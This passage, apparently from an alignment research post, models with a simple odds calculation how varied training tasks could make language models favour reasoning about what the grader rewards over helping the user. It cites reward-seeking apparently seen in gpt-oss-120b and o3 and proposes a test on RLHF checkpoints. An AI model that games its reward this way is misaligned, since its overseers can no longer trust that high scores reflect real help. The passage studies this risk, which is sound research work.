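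A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training tasks could matter. Suppose each successful update multiplies the odds of the strategy behind it by 1.1, and a run has 100 updates spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets ten updates, so its odds grow 2.6-fold. Reasoning about what the grader rewards works on all ten kinds, so its odds grow almost 14,000-fold, and it can overtake tricks that were a thousand times as common at the start. With only one kind of task, both strategies would get all 100 updates, and the trick would keep its lead. In the varied run, the general strategy's odds grow about 5,300 times as much as the trick's. Doubling the length of that run raises this to about 28 million times.

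A more accurate reward model wouldn't change this calculation if both strategies produce equally good answers. RLHF also uses very varied prompts, often with one reward model scoring them all, so learning what that model scores highly could increase reward on almost all of them. But trying to help the user is also a general strategy. If the reward model is accurate, training reinforces that strategy just as strongly, and the outcome may depend on which was more common at the start.

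A more robust reward model could therefore either reduce or increase reward-seeking. It would give the policy fewer chances to game the reward, which should reduce reward-seeking if the gpt-oss-120b result carries over to RLHF. But if developers used it to train for much longer, the extra training could increase reward-seeking, as longer training seems to have done in o3. Researchers could test which effect is larger by applying Højmark and colleagues' method to checkpoints from long RLHF runs, using documents about which responses a reward model scores highly in ordinary conversation.
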